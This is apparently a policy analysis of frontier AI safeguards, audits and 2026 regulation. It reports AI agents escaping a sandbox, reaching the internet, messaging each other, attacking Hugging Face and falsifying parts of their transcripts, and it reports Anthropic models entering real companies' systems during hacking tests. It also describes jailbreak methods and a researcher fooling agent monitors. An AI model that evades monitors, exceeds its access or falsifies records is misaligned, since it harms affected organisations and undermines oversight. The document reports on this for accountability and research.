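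Anthropic also argued, on weaker evidence, that a successful jailbreak makes the model less useful. Graders gave points for correct details, and across the eight questions the jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points as answers from a model without safeguards. On one question the jailbroken answers earned more, 4.8 against 4.4. Testers also moved on as soon as an answer passed, which may explain some of the gap.

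The larger problem is that the challenge tested earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that both changes could make them easier to beat. Anthropic's staff and outside partners did test versions close to release, and they found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks that Anthropic said it could fix.

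Anthropic and the security company HackerOne ran a bug bounty that helped to find vulnerabilities in classifiers Anthropic hadn't yet released. The top reward was $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. That is enough to attract skilled people, but a bounty that finds few or no jailbreaks is only reassuring if the company also publishes how many people took part and how long they spent.

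Government testers in the United States and Britain found further weaknesses. They could get past one early classifier just by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic says it fixed the first problem and made a broader change to its safeguards after the second. This is Anthropic's own account, but the testers could contradict it because it includes the weaknesses, who found them and what changed.

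Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a new generation of the system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described this as the first time that testing of Anthropic's approach had found no universal jailbreaks.

The two tests counted success differently, so the four successes in one and none in the other can't be compared directly. In the public challenge, testers only needed a passing score on each question. An early prototype had already survived about 3,000 hours of attacks under a standard much like the newer test's. The clearer improvements are in efficiency and convenience. The new system needs a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline that Anthropic compared it with, and it refuses only 0.05% of ordinary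 traffic. Both affect whether a control lasts, because a company has less reason to switch off a filter that uses little computing power and rarely blocks ordinary requests.

Attack methods also improved. According to CNAS, testers still found jailbreaks that worked on some questions, and in February the UK AI Security Institute developed a new technique for attacking closed models, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

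### Eleven months without the filters

These tests all measured how well the classifiers resist attack, but none checked whether the classifiers were running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that they had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted eleven months, starting when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards in May 2025.

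According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access with the filters off and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

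This is the same kind of failure as TD Bank's unmonitored ACH payments. Testers could have spent another 10,000 hours attacking Anthropic's public product and learned nothing about the contractor platforms. Listing every route to the model and checking a sample of logs from each would probably have exposed the gap within days.

Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen everything the contractors and staff had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

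That is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate that number with seeded cases. The lookback was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

The same platforms had a second problem. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

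Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were still off. The report had a section on each of the main ASL-3 safeguards and another on changes since the last report, but Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't considered the contractor platforms at all. In August it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. That conclusion is sensible, and regulators should apply it to other developers too.

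METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on a different subject. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk from models that automate research. This disagreement is good evidence that METR did a real review, but it provides no information on the biological safeguards.

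Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to look for omissions in the August report. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, but comparing the public report with the internal record is the right check, and people from outside the company could do it.

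The ASL-3 record therefore contains good evidence of design, fairly good evidence that the classifiers work, and proof that they didn't operate everywhere. Anthropic now promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones, but attackers have learned a lot since 2025, so a classifier as robust as the original might stop fewer of them today.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, and other critics argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model itself under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

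Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have got the wrong impression.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability can also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

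OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning and worded the rule badly. But even if its reading is right, it makes the rule hard to check. If a safeguard depends on an ability that the company can't measure, outsiders can't tell when the safeguard becomes necessary, and the company may not be able to either. Anthropic's 2025 rule dealt with this by requiring ASL-3 unless Anthropic could show that the model was well below the threshold, while OpenAI's reading left the safeguards optional under the same uncertainty.

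The dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that OpenAI had no controls on it. To settle those questions, a regulator would have to ask which safeguards were running in February, on which products, and how they performed in tests. The answers could favour OpenAI even if the critics are right about the wording. By September, the system card for GPT-6 Astra described a monitor for misaligned behaviour, though it had gaps in coverage. Dated records could show whether an earlier version of that monitor covered GPT-5.3-Codex.

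Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before release. Gallagher describes two other cases where outsiders could at least see the conflict. In one, xAI had written that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The conflict was obvious because xAI had set a numerical limit, whereas people can argue for months about what a word like "associated" means.

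In the other case, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for an earlier model. Google had committed to run new evaluations if performance increased materially. It first said that its evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had done more safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, users had Gemini 3.1 Pro for a week before Google published its model card, and the evaluations Google first cited were of an older model.

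### How a revision can weaken a promise

When a company revises its framework, it changes what it must do the next time a safeguard becomes burdensome. Its classifiers usually run the same way that day as they did the day before, so tests give the same results and a regulator who looks only at practice sees no change.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update a safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary, so it can now skip an update it considers unnecessary without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues list several changes of this kind. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and dropped the example of doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. xAI dropped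 a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more leeway. A single revision can also broaden a framework and weaken parts of it, as when Google DeepMind extended its framework to new risks while loosening some of its earlier statements about risks it already covered.

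Developers can also change the threshold at which a control applies. Anthropic's rule on novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models might significantly help such groups but did not meet the new threshold. Those models could plausibly have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording matches the real danger more closely. That may be true, but the change also makes the extra protections less likely to apply.

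The timing of a change to a standard also matters. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many people sharing a jailbreak than from an employee stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before it had to meet the standard.

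The biggest changes concern pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, though it says it might pause in others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision already allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

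If every company measures itself against its rivals, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs, and standards can fall this way without any company breaking a promise.

### The case for flexible rules

Developers have serious arguments for avoiding firm commitments. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its 2026 rewrite.

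Detailed rules also go out of date. Anthropic once required itself to repeat a full set of capability tests every three months. It changed the interval to six months after finding that staff were running frequent tests when they could have been building better ones. It also stopped specifying particular safeguards for future models because nobody knows yet which ones will work. If a regulator had made Anthropic's 2023 rules binding, it might now be enforcing poor tests.

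A third argument is that if a finding of danger means stopping work, people have a strong reason not to find it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The company's activation of ASL-3 is some evidence for his view, since it accepted burdensome safeguards while still unsure that the model needed them. But the same case also suggests that a firm rule can work, because Anthropic had promised to have the safeguards ready and did.

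These arguments support flexibility in methods much more strongly than flexibility in evidence. A company that replaces a classifier with something better shouldn't have to wait for permission to change a document, but it can still publish how long skilled testers needed to beat the old and new versions, and where each one runs. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for its clearer structure but criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it needed to be that its safeguards work. OpenAI could have specified that level of confidence without choosing the safeguards in advance.

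The youth of the science also doesn't explain why a company would change its promises without giving reasons. Anthropic publishes a change log and a list of earlier versions of its policy with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). Other developers could do the same with almost no effort. For each change, a regulator could then ask whether any model already in use would have failed the old rule but passes the new one.

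## What independent auditors would need to see

A change log shows how a developer rewrote its rules, but outsiders need access to the company to find out what its staff and systems do. A few organisations now get some of that access. People often call this work "auditing", but it covers three different jobs.

*Model testing* measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in this way before its release. Such a test needn't involve the developer's controls.

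*Procedural review* checks whether a developer followed its own rules. Anthropic's yearly review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" is an example, and its July 2026 policy keeps that wording. Under that policy, a reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Report on time, gave at least 200 employees the unredacted version and disclosed every redaction. These checks are useful, but a reviewer who made them in February 2026 could have passed Anthropic on all three while its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms.

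A *control audit* tests whether the measures against a risk work. METR did part of such an audit at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past them.

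A regulator could use that result because it comes with a condition. The monitoring is adequate as long as models have to write down their plans and the monitors read them. If a later model can plan an attack without writing anything down, someone has to repeat the test.

### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* grades how much confidence an audit supports, given the auditor's access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. A level 4 audit could still find very poor controls, because the levels grade the audit rather than the developer.

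| Level | Time and scope | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Deception it could rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, on one AI system | Several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Heavy | None |
| 2, moderate | Months at least, on one or more systems and wider company practices | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, incident information, staff interviews | Partial: auditors gather most evidence themselves but assume their samples are representative | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
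| 3, high | Several years, with the whole company in scope | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Low: auditors verify everything material | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with the whole company and its hardware in scope | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Almost none | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, except by wholly new methods |

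A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would apply only to the system tested and to those three weeks. A level 2 auditor could report having repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for a particular launch.

Level 2 is the lowest level at which a regulator would learn much about a control. A level 2 auditor can remove each safeguard to see what it contributes, compare release checklists with what staff remember, and check that the model under audit is the one customers use. A level 1 auditor can switch the classifiers off and on, but mostly has to accept the developer's account of where they run.

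Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and thought it could be ready by the middle of 2026. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. With enough investment, level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though both dates are guesses.

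Three of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, and the paper counts a METR review among the first level 1 audits. These three therefore have some interest in how people rank METR's work, although the paper places it at the lowest level.

The levels also help explain how an audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake *portfolio blindness*, which means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example. A level 1 audit of the public product would have missed them, and a level 2 audit would have found the problem only if its sample included them. A level 3 audit would have covered them automatically.

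But a regulator needn't wait for level 3 to look for gaps like this one. The auditor could check the developer's list of routes to the model against usage records, then choose which routes to inspect. The auditor has to make that choice, because a developer that forgot about a platform will also leave it out of the sample.

### What reviewers have seen so far

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer could get. Government institutes often had better access. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. In some of these collaborations, developers also let the institutes read internal documents and a model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments still concentrated on models, with comparatively little attention to safeguards or to how companies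 manage risk. Some system cards didn't name the evaluators, so readers couldn't ask them what the developer had withheld.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could read the passages withheld from the public and judge whether they mattered. Anthropic's report argued that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

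In 2026, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Because Anthropic revised its report along the way, METR published two versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences.

It did the same in May for its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and was still unconvinced in the updated version. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the revisions. Auditors would do well to keep both versions so that regulators can see what the developer changed in response to criticism.

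METR started each of these reviews from an argument that Anthropic had written. Reviewers can find bad reasoning efficiently this way, but they are poorly placed to find anything the company left out.

The review with the deepest access to raw records took place after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to work at OpenAI's offices, planning to stay for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

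METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is far more than an ordinary level 1 reviewer would see. However, OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, and the scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs and its own investigation. METR didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and didn't check its claims.

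So the review is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the controls that failed. A bank supervisor would treat it as the start of a case and ask someone independent to validate the repairs. According to The Decoder, METR has called for developers to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. That would help, but developers would also need to let the investigators return after the repairs.

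The case also shows why auditors can't simply trust a log. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. An auditor therefore needs some records that the model under investigation couldn't have edited.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Financial auditing has long had trouble with companies that pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers could hardly stay below that limit, since even five clients paying equal fees would each provide 20% of the total.

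METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its assessments, though for the Hugging Face investigation it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its experiments. It also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with developers. The investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for admitting the pressure. But an auditor that refuses money still needs developers to invite it in, so a legal right of access would probably do more for its independence than a new fee arrangement.

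The choice of auditor also matters, because a company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but since April 2026 it has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, nor can the people doing the review or their managers. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on continued work with AI companies, which is sensible but may be hard to satisfy in a field with so few developers.

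A strict rule about who reviews matters little if no review takes place. Anthropic must get a review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that it judges able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The trust can demand a review in other cases, but it hadn't done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic has sometimes gone beyond its minimum, as when it gave METR part of the February report. An AI regulator could also copy the compromise FinCEN used for TD Bank, in which the company proposes several candidates and the regulator chooses one.

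Developers differ on what reviewers may publish. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. OpenAI had more control over the Hugging Face report. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report had over a hundred.

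METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes almost no effort and helps readers know whether the redactions could change the result. A regulator could require every auditor to make such a statement and to explain privately any redaction it objected to.

Nobody has the job of checking AI auditors yet. Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. A regulator could require such signatures immediately.

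Even a good oversight body wouldn't remove every problem. Financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and from auditors who follow procedures but miss what matters. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Printing an assurance level next to the conclusion of an AI audit might reduce that misunderstanding, if readers know what the level means.

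Developers may also refuse an auditor's request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, and they point to financial auditing standards that work this way. FATF's burden-of-proof rule for countries has the same purpose.

### Staff as a source

An auditor can learn from documents how a developer is supposed to make decisions, and from staff which steps people skip. TD Bank employees, for instance, were much franker in internal messages than the bank was in its written programme. Level 2 auditors would interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams and compare their answers with release checklists and records of warnings that staff raised.

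An auditor first has to know whom to interview. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Staff can also be wrong or have grudges, and many own shares and would lose money if an audit went badly. Interviews are therefore most useful when they lead the auditor to something checkable, such as the date a monitor stopped working.

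Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and to more than one possible recipient, at least one of whom must be a board member if the report is about the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February 2026. It also promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Because these are still promises, an auditor would want to see how many reports came in and what happened to the people who made them.

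In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

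Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors in.

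ABC News' report doesn't establish who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have used the rule against people whose work was inconvenient. Either way, the next employee who meets an auditor is likely to be more careful and may hold back something the auditor needs.

A written agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor would agree on what staff may share, through which channels, and who decides unclear cases. Staff who followed the agreement would be safe from discipline. Such an agreement would also have given OpenAI a clear standard to cite if someone broke it. The auditor should also be able to check later whether any staff it interviewed had lost their jobs.

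### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. They attach very high uncertainty to these figures, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests some may be too low. METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000, which is within the range for an entire level 1 audit even without the investigators' pay. Auditing may get cheaper as auditors automate more of it, but they may need more computing power as models become harder to test.

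The expense of audits is a weak objection for the largest developers. TD Bank's repairs in 2026 alone cost roughly a hundred times the annual estimate for the most demanding AI audits. Staff time may be the more serious problem, since the engineers who can explain a classifier to an auditor are often the ones needed to fix it. A regulator could limit the demands on their time by reserving the deeper audits for controls whose failure would do the most harm. It would also have to require audits of every leading developer, because otherwise the careful ones would spend money and staff time that their competitors save.

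The objection about secrecy is stronger. Auditors with deep access could leak a model, customers' data or a working method for getting past a safeguard. Other industries handle comparable risks by having outsiders work on the company's premises, on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material. For example, in a merger, a separate "clean team" can study confidential files without taking part in decisions the information might influence. OpenAI was willing to show METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which suggests that developers can make such arrangements quickly when they want to.

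Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without learning the developer's secrets or revealing its own, especially its test questions. They tried it only on small systems that weren't in use.

The shortage of expertise may be the hardest to fix. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and excluding all of these people might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclose them. Someone who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit. Large accounting or security firms could also supply people who know how to inspect records and interview staff, and hire specialists for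 the rest.

Auditors who are short of staff can use AI to do some of the work, as the Hugging Face team did. The transcripts were too long for three investigators to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. An auditor who does this should plant known cases in the material to measure how much the agents miss.

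## What regulators can compel, and the agent incidents of 2026

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, but most duties in the new AI laws require developers to write something down. Only a few powers let a regulator read internal records or run its own test.

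*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the California and EU rules that bind the largest developers. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It is stricter for those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties starting at 10²⁵ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta hasn't, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

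| What a regulator can get | Where | What it shows about a control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published policy | California; New York from January 1, 2027 | Its design, as the developer describes it |
| A risk report | California, as regular summaries of the risk from models used inside the company | The developer's own view of the remaining risk |
| An incident report | California and the EU; New York from 2027 | That it failed, and what the developer did next |
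| Internal records | The EU, through requests for information | Whether it existed and ran |
| An independent audit | Illinois, yearly from 2028 | Its effect, but only if the auditor tests it |
| The regulator's own test | The EU, through model evaluations; the US government, mostly by agreement | Its effect, if the test includes it |

### Which duties concern a control's effect

California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outsiders and protect their models from theft. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that promises to run a classifier therefore has to run it, but doesn't have to show that it stops attackers unless the framework promised that too.

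This gives developers a reason to promise less. Violations of more precise commitments are easier to prove, as xAI's numerical limit on lying showed. California's maximum fine for one violation is also small. TD Bank's penalties were about three thousand times as large. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $15 million for a company with sales of $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code, the deadline is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Code also requires companies to explain the root cause and list the corrective measures they have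 "taken or recommended". They must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. A regulator could compare these reports to check whether a company carried out the measures it recommended.

These deadlines help only with incidents the developer notices, because the time limit starts when it discovers them. They may also not cover incidents that do little damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. California's categories mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic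 risk and occurs outside tests designed to bring it out.

Some duties in the EU's Code do concern whether controls work. Signatories must decide which attackers they intend to keep away from their models and adopt security measures adequate to do so. They should also hire outside evaluators for each new model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. Evaluators can use that version to test the model's abilities, but not its safeguards.

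The EU's strongest powers are in the AI Act itself. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. If these aren't enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model directly. Companies that haven't signed the Code may face more requests for information and model evaluations, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. This gives developers some of the same incentive to show their compliance that FATF's rule on missing evidence gives countries.

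Regulators can also learn about internal records from staff. California protects employees who work on risk if they tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. A regulator can learn from a tip which record to request, which is useful when it doesn't know that a control has failed.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will reveal more if the auditors test controls than if they only review procedures.

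Federal testing in the United States can measure the effect of risk controls, but it relies mainly on developers' cooperation. Anthropic says that work by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute has materially improved the security of its systems. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The June export controls on Fable 5 gave the government considerable influence over one repair, but no published standard specified what other developers would have to show.

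### A repair that lasted less than two days

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 show what regulators would have to uncover with these powers. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with its production safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both and then broke into Hugging Face.

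OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service.

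OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed shared credentials and blocked the known route of attack. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Early on July 8, less than 48 hours after the repair, agents reached the internet again by another route. Even if the three failed attempts had been independent trials, they would have ruled out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

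OpenAI had fixed the hole it knew about, but the agents were still prone to look for another. The leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't understand why the agents' messages mattered, even though colleagues had seen some of them in May. If a regulator had asked on July 7 whether OpenAI had corrected the problem, OpenAI could have honestly said yes and given dates and technical details. To find out that the repair was inadequate, somebody would have had to attack the rebuilt system or connect the reports from May with the outage in July.

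The agents breached Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the cause. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

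OpenAI would not have had to file an incident report in May or June if it didn't recognise what it had seen as an incident. The on-call team's records would show the June 27 decision not to stop the run, but a regulator could obtain them only with the power to demand internal documents. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that decision, since outsiders might never have learned of it otherwise.

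### The open connection at Anthropic's tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving three different models, found among 141,006 runs. In each, the model got into a real organisation's systems while trying to solve a hacking exercise. The exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

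The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic didn't find it until late July. The two affected organisations that it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference during those months, because nobody who could file a report knew that an incident had happened.

The three models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

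A fourth incident came to light in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI-assisted search of the 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

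The first search had therefore missed one of the four incidents now known. Finding all four again is a modest test of the second search, because Anthropic already knew about them when it ran that search. Planting unfamiliar examples among the transcripts would help estimate how many other incidents the search might miss.

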